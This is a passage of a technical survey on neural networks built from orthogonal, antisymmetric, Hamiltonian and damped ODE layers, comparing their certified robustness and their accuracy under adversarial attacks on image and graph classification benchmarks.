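The matrix in the second form is the Cayley transform of A/2. The eigenvalues of A are imaginary, so I − A/2 has no zero eigenvalue and the inverse always exists. The step preserves length because, if m is the midpoint (x + z)/2, then ‖z‖² − ‖x‖² = (z − x)ᵀ(z + x) = 2(Am)ᵀm = 0.

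The next table compares four ways to take one step when A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

| Step | Matrix | Rotation | Lengths multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact flow | e^A | 57.3° | 1 |
| Midpoint rule | (I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2) | 53.1° | 1 |
| Explicit Euler | I + A | 45° | 1.41 |
| Implicit Euler | (I − A)⁻¹ | 45° | 0.71 |

Explicit Euler breaks the guarantee by stretching distances, as it did for the harmonic oscillator. Implicit Euler decreases the norm, although Meunier and colleagues write that it increases it. It would keep the certificate valid but would make gradients vanish in a deep network.

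Image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. Trockman and Kolter's Cayley layer (2021) works on the image's spatial frequencies, where a convolution becomes a separate small matrix for each frequency. Singla and Feizi's skew orthogonal convolution (2021) sums the first few terms of the series e^A = I + A + A²/2 + …. Brau and colleagues point out that it has to do this for every input, so its running time grows with the number of terms. Stopping early also leaves an error. For the matrix A in the table, stopping after A²/2 would stretch lengths by 12%, and a certificate has to account for any such stretching.

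These layers are now fast enough for large images. The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) reports that they are about 10% slower than unconstrained convolutions on benchmarks the size of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

### Nonlinearity from folding

A stack of orthogonal layers multiplies out to one orthogonal matrix, so it is no more expressive than a single linear layer. These networks get their nonlinearity from activation functions between the flows. If each activation has Lipschitz constant 1, the whole network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

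ReLU qualifies, but it maps all negative inputs to zero, which erases the differences between them. The absolute value also qualifies, and it preserves the length of small perturbations because its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. GroupSort, another common choice, divides the coordinates into groups and sorts each one. A small perturbation usually doesn't change the order, so sorting only rearranges the perturbation's entries and preserves its length.

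The absolute value folds space by mapping x and −x to the same point, and GroupSort does the same with (1, 2) and (2, 1). No flow map can do this, since two trajectories of a differential equation with a Lipschitz vector field never meet. A non-expansive volume-preserving flow must be linear, but this restriction doesn't apply to these networks because they alternate linear flows with folds. They are therefore no longer neural ODEs from input to output.

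Networks built from any number of square orthogonal layers and folds have gradients that neither vanish nor explode, and their Lipschitz constant is 1. A nonlinear Hamiltonian flow cannot have both properties. These networks do because their sensitivity matrix is orthogonal at almost every input, so all its singular values are 1.

Restricting L to 1 excludes steep functions but may exclude little else. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with bounded weights can approximate any Lipschitz function. The proof uses the largest change in any coordinate as its measure of distance, and Brau and colleagues caution that it does not carry over directly to Euclidean distance. They also say that such approximation results cover only functions with a single output, whereas a classifier has one output per class.

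### Convex potential layers

Meunier and colleagues place orthogonal layers in a wider family of non-expansive flows:

y' = −∇f(y) + Ay,

where f is a convex function and A is antisymmetric. The symmetric part of the Jacobian is minus the matrix of second derivatives of f. Since f is convex, this has no positive eigenvalues, and the logarithmic norm bound gives L ≤ 1. The gradient term can pull trajectories together, so the flow is not undamped in general. But it need not be contracting either, because f can be flat in some directions.

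They discretise the two terms separately. The midpoint rule or the exponential handles Ay, and explicit Euler is safe for −∇f if the step h is small enough. If the second derivatives of f have eigenvalues between 0 and M, an Euler step has a symmetric derivative with eigenvalues between 1 − hM and 1, which stay between −1 and 1 as long as h ≤ 2/M.

For f they use a sum of integrated activations, just as Galimberti and colleagues do for the energy H. If the activation slopes lie between 0 and 1, M is at most ‖W‖², and the largest safe step gives the convex potential layer

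z = x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

Apart from the step size, this layer is a forward Euler Hamiltonian layer with J replaced by −I. With that change, the layer never increases the distance between two inputs.

If W is a single row with norm 1, b = 0 and σ is ReLU, the layer reflects one half of space onto the other. The exact gradient flow could not fold space this way, so the fold comes from the size of the Euler step.

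The reflections also explain why a network can do without the term Ay. Two reflections in a row make a rotation, and every orthogonal matrix is a product of reflections. Products of linear gradient steps can produce every linear map with Lipschitz constant 1, although Meunier and colleagues state that they cannot produce some of them. The singular value decomposition writes any such map as the product of an orthogonal matrix, a diagonal matrix and another orthogonal matrix, and the diagonal matrix is itself a permitted step.

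The layer requires ‖W‖. Meunier and colleagues estimate it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose. They run one iteration per training step and 100 before computing certificates. Brau and colleagues warn that power iteration approaches the norm from below. An underestimate makes the step slightly too long and the certified radius slightly too large. A method that approaches the norm from above would be safe.

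Such errors can make certificates wrong. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the code of another Lipschitz-based certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for an even larger share of the images.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while the accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound.

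In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) compared Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 and several other image datasets, and reported the highest certified accuracies for their own network at nearly every radius. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with those of the earlier layers. The first three rows come from tests by Meunier and colleagues, and the rest from Hu and colleagues. BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, builds its orthogonal matrices from reflections.

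| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| Skew orthogonal, 20 layers (2021) | 78.0% | 62.7% | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Convex potential, largest (2021) | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters (2026) | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
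| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, extra training images (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The extra images in the last row came from an image generator. Without them, an older network called AOL still held the record at the largest radius, with 49.0%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

LipNeXt is undamped until its final pooling step. Each block multiplies the state by orthogonal matrices, shifts some of the features by one pixel and takes the absolute value of some coordinates. The shifts replace convolutions because Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Antisymmetric matrices appear in the training procedure rather than in the layers. Each update multiplies an orthogonal matrix by the exponential of a small antisymmetric one, so the result stays orthogonal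 up to a small error. Once per pass through the data, the program replaces the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

Adding layers does not weaken these certificates. Hu and colleagues varied the number of layers at a fixed width on 400 ImageNet classes. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, and was 26.8% with 128.

Accuracy on the full ImageNet collection remains modest. The largest LipNeXt model, with two billion parameters, classified 57.0% of test images correctly and certified 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 classified 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4%.

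A Lipschitz bound of 1 can still be loose. Under attack at a distance of 0.8 on CIFAR-10, the smallest convex potential network kept over ten percentage points more accuracy than a ten-layer skew orthogonal one, although their certified accuracies differed by less than three points at every radius in the table. Meunier and colleagues suggest that the convex potential network's true constant is well below 1, so its certificates understate its robustness.

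### Why shrinking alone does not help

Uniform shrinking leaves certified radii unchanged, because it reduces the margin as much as it reduces L. Uniform damping of the linear antisymmetric flow is an example:

y' = Ay − y, so y(T) = e^(−T)·e^(TA)y(0).

The Lipschitz constant falls from 1 to e^(−T), which is about 0.00005 at T = 10, and the flow is contracting. But if the output layer is linear with no bias, every prediction stays the same, so the damping removes no adversarial examples. Training could also undo the damping by multiplying the output weights by e^T.

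With constant offsets in the scores, shrinking does change predictions. As T grows, the offsets outweigh the part of the scores that depends on the input, and the network eventually assigns every image to the class with the largest offset. It is then perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

Changing the softmax temperature, which divides all the scores before they become probabilities, also leaves the certified radii unchanged. *LiST* treats the temperature as an implicit control on the Lipschitz constant L. Doubling the temperature makes the network less confident, but it halves both L and the margin, so their ratio stays the same.

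A large margin also doesn't mean much without a known L. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary 56-layer residual network with a Lipschitz-bounded one on a single CIFAR-10 image. The residual network had a margin of 10.2, yet a perturbation of length 0.07 reduced it to zero. The Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34 when L = 1.

Fixing L at 1 stops training from enlarging the margin just by scaling up the scores, but it does not make the margin large. Brau and colleagues warn that a network with L = 1 can have valid certificates with radii close to zero if training does not encourage a large margin. One remedy is a loss that penalises any image whose margin is below √2·L·ε, where ε is the desired radius.

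Shrinking can raise the certified radius when it affects some coordinates more than others. Suppose a flow multiplies one coordinate by 1 and another by 10, and the output layer reads only the first, with Lipschitz constant 1. The true Lipschitz constant from input to scores is 1, but the product of the flow's and output layer's constants is 10, so a margin of 1 gives a certified radius of only 0.07. Damping the second coordinate by a factor of 10 raises the radius to 0.71. The classifier computes the same function and is no more robust, but the upper bound on its Lipschitz constant is now tight. Contraction is one way to obtain a tight bound in a nonlinear flow, where the orthogonal construction is unavailable.

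## Attack tests of undamped networks

Nonlinear antisymmetric and Hamiltonian networks rarely have useful robustness certificates, so researchers have tested them with attacks. In one such test, published in 2020, antisymmetric weights appeared strikingly robust, but the same paper showed that this was mainly due to the numerical solver.

### The SONet block and its theorem

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, built image classifiers from the block

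x' = σ(−Wᵀz − γx), z' = σ(Wx − γz).

SONet, short for "stabilized neural ODE network", is a network made of these blocks. The weights acting on the pair (x, z) form an antisymmetric matrix, as in Haber and Ruthotto's paired design. The factor γ sets the damping. In most blocks the input goes into both x(0) and z(0), and the final z is the output.

Their theorem assumes that σ always has a positive slope and that γ is small and positive. It states that the block is Lyapunov stable with respect to its input. Even with a sound proof, this would not give a certified radius.

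The proof stacks x and z into one vector y and writes A for the antisymmetric weight matrix, so the Jacobian is D(A − γI). The argument that shows the eigenvalues of DA are imaginary also correctly shows that the Jacobian's eigenvalues have negative real parts. The proof then concludes from this that ‖y(t)‖ ≤ ‖y(0)‖, which does not follow because D changes as the state moves.

A block with a single unit in each half is enough to show the gap. With W = 1, γ = 0 and σ = tanh, it is the planar network y' = J·tanh(y). At (0.5, 2), the squared norm changes at the rate

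2·(−0.5·tanh 2 + 2·tanh 0.5) ≈ 0.88,

so the norm is rising. It is still rising there with γ = 0.1. Giving x and z the same starting value, as SONet does, puts the undamped state at a point of its loop nearest to the origin. From there the norm rises by up to 41%, depending on the starting value.

A more serious problem is that the theorem concerns the distance between two trajectories, but the proof bounds only the distance of one trajectory from the origin. In a linear system, the second bound implies a bound on the first distance. It does not in the planar tanh network, where bounded states drift out of phase, so the theorem's conclusion is false when γ = 0. With tanh and a positive γ, the conclusion holds for each input because the damping brings every trajectory to rest at the same point. But Huang and colleagues set γ to zero in their experiments unless they stated otherwise.

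### Results on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues tested a full SONet and a ten-layer residual network in which an antisymmetric block replaced only the first layer. They trained both on clean images. For comparison, they trained an ordinary ten-layer residual network with TRADES, a method that includes attacked images in training.

The attacks could change each colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the training loss. The Carlini–Wagner attack also follows gradients, but its loss compares class scores directly. The gradient-free attack, SPSA, estimates a direction from the scores of randomly altered copies of the image. The table gives accuracy for the wider version of each network.

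| Network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner | Gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, antisymmetric first layer | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| Full SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| Residual, trained with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

A single antisymmetric block was 17 percentage points more accurate than an adversarially trained network under the 20-step attack and 15 points more accurate on clean images, but the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

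A gradient-free attack has less information than a gradient-based one and normally does less damage, as happened with the TRADES network. Against the antisymmetric block, the gradient-free attack did far more damage than 1,000 steps of PGD, which suggests that the gradients PGD followed were misleading. Huang and colleagues call this gradient masking.

The 0% result rules out any certificate that covers these perturbations, but a certificate for smaller ones is still possible. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 0.031 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.7, four times the largest radius at which the previous section reported certified accuracies for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues attacked their networks at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, but only with PGD, and the antisymmetric block kept at least 57% accuracy. Given the other results, that figure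 is weak evidence of the block's true robustness.

### Fixed and adaptive solver steps

The SONet experiments used DOPRI5, a solver that chooses its own step sizes. It computes two estimates of each step, takes their difference as the error, and shortens the step if the error exceeds a set tolerance. To test whether the choice of solver mattered, Huang and colleagues trained networks with different solvers and attacked each with PGD. They used a larger residual network as the base and also tested an ordinary neural ODE without antisymmetric weights. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy after 20 PGD steps and after 1,000.

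| Solver | Antisymmetric first layer | Ordinary neural ODE |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, fixed steps | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, fixed steps | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 71.20%, 63.20% | 42.69%, 13.14% |
| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 63.87%, 46.20% | 36.19%, 7.75% |

Two other adaptive solvers gave similar results for the antisymmetric block. Its accuracy under the 20-step attack was above 57% for all nine combinations of adaptive solver and tolerance. With fixed steps, its accuracy under this attack was zero, although the networks classified more than 92% of clean images correctly.

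Antisymmetric weights raised accuracy under PGD with adaptive steps but made no difference with fixed steps, so they seem to have strengthened the masking instead of making the network more robust.

An adaptive solver interferes with the attack because its steps depend on the image. As PGD alters the image, the steps change, which effectively changes the network's layers. In an ordinary neural ODE with a tolerance of 0.1, the first step ended at time 0.262 after one iteration of the attack and at 0.244 after 1,000. With a tolerance of 0.001, the shift was smaller, but the solver eventually added an extra step. Huang and colleagues argue that these changes disturb the gradient, so it no longer points reliably towards a misclassification.

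The solver comparison supports this explanation well, but some details remain open. The masking persisted at the tight tolerance, so it does not depend on solving the differential equation crudely. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded even though it also uses gradients. Both successful attacks compare class scores, while PGD used the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient becomes very small when the network is confident. Small disturbances from the solver may matter most then. Huang and colleagues did not test the two effects separately, so the "might" in their title is appropriate.

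Later papers do not always mention the correction. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) describes SONet as provably stable and robust without adversarial training, without mentioning the solver's role. It also reports that other groups made neural ODEs more robust by using a larger solver tolerance at test time than the one used in training and, typically, by the attacker. Gradient masking could explain that gain too, since the attacker then follows the gradients of a slightly different computation.

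### The case for energy conservation in graph networks

The best experimental evidence in favour of conserving energy comes from networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, argue that Lyapunov stability is not enough for robustness and that energy conservation helps.

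Their argument against relying on Lyapunov stability is sound. If a flow has a single equilibrium that attracts every state, it pulls nodes of different classes together. In their example, x₁' = −x₁ and x₂' = −5x₂, the flow has shrunk the first coordinate by a factor of 20 and the second by a factor of more than three million by time 3. A fixed linear classifier that uses both coordinates then depends almost entirely on the first, so a tiny change in x₁ can change the class of a point that differs from the others mainly in x₂. A classifier trained with the flow could compensate with a much larger weight on x₂, but stability doesn't guarantee that it will.

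In their own design, HANG, every node k has a feature vector q_k and a momentum vector p_k. Stacked over all nodes, these become the positions q and momenta p of a Hamiltonian system. The energy H is itself a small graph network:

H = ‖G₂·tanh(G₁(q, p))‖,

where each G combines a node's values with those of its neighbours. A variant called HANG-quad uses a kinetic energy that is quadratic in p and a potential energy designed to have many local minima, so that the network can have many Lyapunov stable equilibria. In both versions the classifier reads only the final q.

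Zhao and colleagues reason that an attacker usually changes a small part of the graph, while H depends on all of it. The attacker would have to redirect some nodes without violating a global constraint, and they expect the whole system to absorb the disturbance.

This reasoning has a gap because conservation keeps H constant along each trajectory but does not tie the attacked trajectory to the original one. The attacked trajectory starts with its own value of H and conserves that value. Adding nodes or edges also changes the function H, and therefore the vector field. Even a perfect bound on the sensitivity matrix would not cover such an attack, because that matrix is defined for a fixed vector field.

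### Results under graph attacks

The experiments are more impressive than the argument. In the main tests, the attacker injected new nodes with chosen features and links but could not alter existing nodes. The table shows accuracy on Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, under a PGD-based injection attack. The attacker computes the transferred version on a different neural network, and the full-access version using the gradients of the neural network under attack.

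| Network | No attack | Transferred attack | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANG | 89.9% | 81.8% | 68.6% |
| HANG-quad | 88.1% | 87.7% | 87.6% |
| GraphCON, coupled oscillators | 88.8% | 45.1% | 36.9% |
| GRAND, heat diffusion | 88.4% | 44.6% | 39.5% |
| Ordinary graph convolutions | 88.5% | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Adaptive step sizes cannot explain these results, because the main experiments used forward Euler with three steps of size 1. On another citation network, Citeseer, HANG's accuracy under the transferred attack ranged from 70.6% to 73.6% across four solvers.

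But the same comparison weakens the case for energy conservation as the source of the robustness. On Citeseer, forward Euler did about as well as a symplectic version of Euler's method, even though forward Euler does not generally conserve energy, especially with steps this large.

Another possible explanation is that HANG's equation limits how far the state can move. The slope of tanh is at most 1 and the gradient of a norm has length 1, so the gradient of H cannot be longer than ‖G₁‖·‖G₂‖. Three Euler steps therefore move the whole state by at most 3·‖G₁‖·‖G₂‖, however extreme the injected features are. This limit holds whether or not the solver conserves energy. An ordinary graph convolution passes on a neighbour's features in proportion to their size, so an injected node can have a much larger effect. The trained weights determine whether HANG's limit is tight enough to explain the results.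 Attacking a network that uses the same H but moves towards lower energy would help to separate the two explanations.

HANG's advantage also depends on the attack. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, Zhao and colleagues used Metattack, which adds and removes edges before training. With 25% of the edges altered, HANG reached 65.8% accuracy, slightly less than the diffusion network GRAND at 67.7%. GRAND was also ahead with 10%, 15% or 20% altered. HANG-quad, the variant with an added stability condition, did much better, with 86.9% accuracy at 25%.

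On Cora, a smaller citation network, HANG-quad's clean accuracy was about seven points lower than HANG's, and it failed under larger injection attacks. At the largest budget, the MetaGIA attack reduced HANG-quad's accuracy to 16.7%, below the 31.2% of an ordinary graph convolutional network, while HANG's accuracy was 68.4%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that combining Lyapunov stability with conservation helps only against minor changes to the graph.

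The same experiment shows that an attack can be an unreliable measure of robustness. Under MetaGIA, HANG-quad's accuracy on Cora was 18.2% with limits of 120 nodes and 80 edges, 59.5% with limits of 140 and 100, and 17.8% with limits of 160 and 120. An attacker with a larger budget can always use the smaller attack, so the 59.5% overstates the network's robustness at that budget by at least 41 points.

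HANG-quad's results with full access call for similar caution. On Citeseer, its accuracy was 72.2% under the PGD-based attack and 71.9% without an attack. The network may really be insensitive to small injections, or its gradients may not help the attacker. A gradient-free attack, of the kind that exposed SONet, would help tell which.

### Later tests

*Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution* (2024) included HANG-quad in a later comparison under Metattack. It lists accuracies of about 85% on Pubmed at all three attack strengths, in line with the original results, and between 62% and 68% on Cora and Citeseer. The paper also used adaptive attacks, which take the particular defence into account, but did not include HANG-quad in those tests. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) ran six attacks against four defended graph networks in one set of tests, none of which was a Hamiltonian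 network.

Recent work on other neural ODEs has mostly turned to designs that pull trajectories together. De Marinis and colleagues compare several of these designs but no undamped network, and they use only single-step gradient attacks. Zakwan and colleagues compare a Hamiltonian network with a contractive one on noisy MNIST images, but random noise is a much weaker test than an attack. In *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) still describe neural ODEs in general as intrinsically robust, which is hard to reconcile with the 0% results for fixed-step neural ODEs.

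Some recent papers check for gradient masking. In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025), PGD applied directly to the regularised network reduced its MNIST accuracy to 64.9%, while attacks computed on an unregularised network reduced it only to 89.3%. The direct attack was stronger, as expected if its gradients are informative. But the two networks had the same architecture, so if a solver masked the gradients in both, the transferred attack would be weak too and the comparison would not reveal the masking. A gradient-free attack avoids this problem.

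Researchers can also measure sensitivity directly, without relying on an attack to find a misclassified image. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) uses the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent, (1/T) log‖Φ(T)‖, as a local indicator of vulnerability. A high value at an image that PGD fails to break is a reason to try a stronger attack. A low value is reassuring only for very small perturbations, because larger ones can reach states where the sensitivity is higher.

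## Damping that loses energy but does not ensure contraction

Antisymmetric networks included damping from the start to correct the numerical method. Haber and Ruthotto used the weight matrix ½(K − Kᵀ − γI), where γ is a small constant, so their effective damping is γ/2. In AntisymmetricRNN, Chang and colleagues used W − Wᵀ − γI. Both groups call the extra term diffusion and added it to offset the growth that forward Euler causes when eigenvalues are imaginary. Haber and Ruthotto thought a small γ might also make the network less sensitive to noise. They warned that a large γ can make learning ill-posed, and noted that a better numerical method would need no damping.

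### How much damping forward Euler needs

Consider a damped rotation y' = (A − γI)y in the plane, where A turns the state at frequency ω. One Euler step multiplies the state by (1 − hγ)I + hA. The vector Ay is perpendicular to y and ω times as long, so by Pythagoras the step multiplies every length by

√((1 − hγ)² + h²ω²).

This factor is at most 1 if h²(γ² + ω²) ≤ 2hγ, which gives the step limit

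h ≤ 2γ/(γ² + ω²).

When the damping γ is weak, the largest safe step is roughly 2γ/ω², so doubling the frequency ω cuts it to a quarter. The largest safe step peaks at 1/ω, when γ = ω. Increasing γ further requires smaller steps, because larger ones overshoot.

Chang and colleagues illustrate their damping with γ = 0.15, ω = 2 and h = 0.1, which is above the limit of 0.075. Near the origin, each layer still lengthens the state by 0.5%, compared with 2% without damping. Yet they observed trajectories that stay at a constant distance from the origin. This is probably because tanh flattens away from the origin, which slows the rotation and so reduces the Euler growth faster than it reduces the damping. Growth and damping balance at a distance of roughly 0.6.

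### Choosing γ in practice

No single γ satisfies the step limit for every network, because ω depends on the learned weights. With γ = 0.01 and h = 0.1, for example, the limit holds only for ω up to about 0.45, and training can push ω higher.

Chang and colleagues tested γ on a memory task in which a network receives a CIFAR-10 image row by row over 32 steps, followed by 968 steps of random noise, and then classifies the image. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network with gates that control its memory, reached 11.6% accuracy, barely better than guessing. AntisymmetricRNN reached 48.3%, and a version with a gate reached 54.7%. They also varied γ from 0.001 to 10 and the total length from 100 to 800 steps, and computed the eigenvalues of the sensitivity matrix from the first state to the last. The eigenvalues were centred on 1 over a broad range of γ, but large values of γ made the gradients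 vanish.

They take eigenvalues near 1 as a sign that gradients neither explode nor vanish, but a matrix with such eigenvalues can still stretch a perturbation a great deal. After n loops, the undamped planar tanh network has a sensitivity matrix close to a shear with rows (1, 0) and (−3.5n, 1). Both of its eigenvalues are 1 for every n, but its norm grows without limit as n increases.

Rusch and colleagues found γ harder to choose. In randomly initialised networks, only specific values stopped the gradient from growing exponentially. They knew of no rule for setting γ and h together, and wrote that learning is so sensitive to both that a user has to search a dense grid of values. On MNIST digits read one pixel at a time, their AntisymmetricRNN reached at most 87%, while Chang and colleagues had reported 98.0%. Rusch and colleagues attribute such gaps to the effort spent on training. The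 two papers are compatible if a wide range of γ works once the other settings are well tuned.

Neither group asked how much damping would limit the effect of an input perturbation. The answer depends on where the damping enters the equation.

### Damping inside the activation

Both of these designs put the damping inside the activation function:

y' = σ((A − γI)y + b).

The Jacobian is D(A − γI), so the activation slopes multiply the damping as well as the weights. A saturated unit, whose slope is close to zero, loses nearly all its damping.

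Take the unit rotation in the plane, with A = [[0, −1], [1, 0]] and slopes d₁ and d₂. The symmetric part of the Jacobian is

[[−γd₁, (d₂ − d₁)/2], [(d₂ − d₁)/2, −γd₂]].

Every small perturbation is shrinking in Euclidean length if both eigenvalues of this matrix are negative. Its diagonal entries are negative, so the remaining condition is a positive determinant, γ²d₁d₂ > (d₁ − d₂)²/4, or

γ > |d₁ − d₂| / (2√(d₁d₂)).

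When the two tanh slopes are equal, any positive γ is enough to prevent local expansion. With slopes of 1 and 0.07, γ must exceed about 1.75. If the first slope stays at 1 and the second unit has an input of 5, the second slope is about 0.0002 and γ must exceed 37. The required γ grows without bound as one slope tends to zero and the other stays fixed. Every pair of tanh slopes occurs at some state because A − γI is invertible, so no γ makes this flow non-expansive in Euclidean distance over the whole plane.

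Small values of γ lower the worst growth rate only slightly. At slopes of 1 and 0.07, γ = 0.1 reduces it from 0.46 to 0.41. The growth can also accumulate. In the earlier example, where two units repeatedly swap slopes of 1 and 1/4, the undamped network stretches one perturbation fourfold per cycle. With γ = 0.1 inside the activation and the same switching times, the damped network still stretches one perturbation 2.7-fold per cycle, even though every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a negative real part at all times.

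The outcome is better if distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, known as the maximum norm. Let δ be the difference between two trajectories, and suppose coordinate i currently has the largest absolute difference. The activation turns a difference in its input into that difference times some average slope dᵢ, so |δᵢ| changes at a rate of at most

dᵢ·(−γ + Σⱼ|aᵢⱼ|)·|δᵢ|.

The slope multiplies the damping and the weights of row i equally, so it cannot make the bracket positive. If γ is at least the largest absolute row sum of A, the largest difference never grows, so the flow is non-expansive in the maximum norm. For the unit rotation, this condition is γ ≥ 1. Even with a larger γ, the flow is not contracting over the whole plane, because the decay rate tends to zero as units saturate.

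This result also bounds Euclidean sensitivity. A vector's Euclidean length is at least its largest entry in absolute value and at most √n times that, so the flow map's Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most √n. In two dimensions with γ ≥ 1, some perturbations grow for a while, but none grows by more than a factor of √2, about 1.41. A network can therefore have a certificate in the Euclidean norm even if some perturbations grow in that norm.

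The row sums make this condition hard to meet for wide layers. If A is a 64 × 64 matrix with random off-diagonal entries of ±0.1, the absolute values of those entries sum to 6.3 in each row, while ‖A‖ is typically about 1.6.

### Damping outside the activation

Moving the damping outside the activation gives

y' = −γy + σ(Ay + b),

with Jacobian −γI + DA. Saturation no longer weakens the damping. The earlier bound of ‖A‖/2 on the logarithmic norm of DA becomes s‖A‖/2 if the slopes lie between 0 and s. The term −γI lowers every eigenvalue of the symmetric part by γ, so the flow is non-expansive in Euclidean distance if

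γ ≥ s‖A‖/2.

If γ is strictly larger than s‖A‖/2, the flow is contracting with C = 1, and distances between trajectories shrink exponentially at a rate of at least γ − s‖A‖/2. For the random 64-coordinate matrix and tanh, a γ of about 0.8 is enough.

The table compares the two placements for the unit rotation with tanh.

| Damping | Distance | γ needed for a non-expansive flow |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the activation | Euclidean | no value is enough |
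| Inside the activation | Maximum norm | at least 1 |
| Outside the activation | Euclidean | at least 1/2 |
| Outside the activation | Maximum norm | at least 1 |

Without antisymmetry, the damping required in the Euclidean norm doubles. *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks* (Erichson, Azencot and colleagues, 2020) studies the equation y' = By + σ(Wy + b) with general matrices B and W. If B = −γI, its first stability condition becomes γ > s‖W‖. *RNNs Evolving on an Equilibrium Manifold* (2019) likewise recommends keeping the norm of the weight matrix at or below γ, and sets γ to 1. The requirement doubles because a general weight matrix can amplify a perturbation at the full rate s‖W‖, as W = I does where all slopes equal s, while an antisymmetric matrix amplifies only through differences between slopes.

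Erichson and colleagues conclude from their condition that every trajectory converges exponentially to an equilibrium, if one exists. For B = −γI, the logarithmic norm gives the stronger result that, under the same condition, any two trajectories approach each other at a rate of at least γ − s‖W‖. Erichson and colleagues also point out that training can move the weights outside the stable region. A certificate would therefore have to check the condition on the trained weights.

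They also attacked three recurrent networks trained on MNIST, with each digit presented as 98 groups of eight pixels. The DeepFool attack searches for the nearest decision boundary. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Network | PGD | DeepFool, Euclidean | DeepFool, maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained neural ODE | 88.5% | 69.6% | 44.5% |
| Antisymmetric, damping inside | 84.7% | 83.4% | 44.3% |
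| Lipschitz network, damping outside | 93.0% | 89.2% | 54.1% |

The antisymmetric network beat the unconstrained one under only one of the three attacks, so its weights and inner damping gave no consistent protection. The network with a linear term outside the activation did best under all three. This fits the calculation, but the comparison does not show that the term's placement was the cause, because that network's weights were also less restricted. The attacks used only seven iterations.

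### The energy balance

Damping in a Hamiltonian network has a more natural form. A port-Hamiltonian system follows

y' = (J − R)∇H(y) + Gu,

where J is antisymmetric, R is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and u is an outside input that acts through the matrix G. Engineers use such systems to model machines that lose energy to friction and receive it from motors. With fixed weights, the energy changes at the rate

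dH/dt = ∇HᵀJ∇H − ∇HᵀR∇H + ∇HᵀGu = −∇HᵀR∇H + ∇HᵀGu.

The J term vanishes because J is antisymmetric. Without an input, the energy H cannot rise, so the state stays in the set where H is at most its initial value. If H tends to infinity in every direction, this set is bounded and so is the trajectory.

Energy loss alone does not guarantee that a trajectory converges. If all eigenvalues of R are positive, the energy falls wherever ∇H is nonzero. A bounded trajectory cannot keep losing energy at a fixed rate, so it approaches points where ∇H = 0. If these points are isolated, it converges to one of them.

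In *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Roth, Klein and colleagues (2025) build these conditions into networks that learn the motion of physical systems. They represent H with a network that is convex in its input and adjust it to have a single minimum at a chosen point. Every trajectory is then bounded, and if R has only positive eigenvalues, every trajectory converges to that point. If some eigenvalues of R are zero, their theorem guarantees boundedness and a Lyapunov stable equilibrium, but not convergence. They consider a failure to converge unlikely unless R vanishes over a large region. But convergence can fail even if R vanishes nowhere. For example, if two identical oscillators have friction only between them, the friction removes no energy once the oscillators move in step, so they swing forever, although learned weights would rarely be this symmetric.

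None of this bounds how much the distance between two trajectories can grow, even with a convex energy and damping in every direction. In the first section's example, the state decays towards the origin at the rate e^(−t) while circling it at an angular speed equal to its squared distance from the origin. That system is port-Hamiltonian, with H = ½‖y‖², R = I and J equal to ‖y‖² times a quarter turn. It meets every condition of the theorem by Roth and colleagues, and every trajectory converges to the origin, but the distance between neighbouring trajectories can first grow by an arbitrarily large factor.

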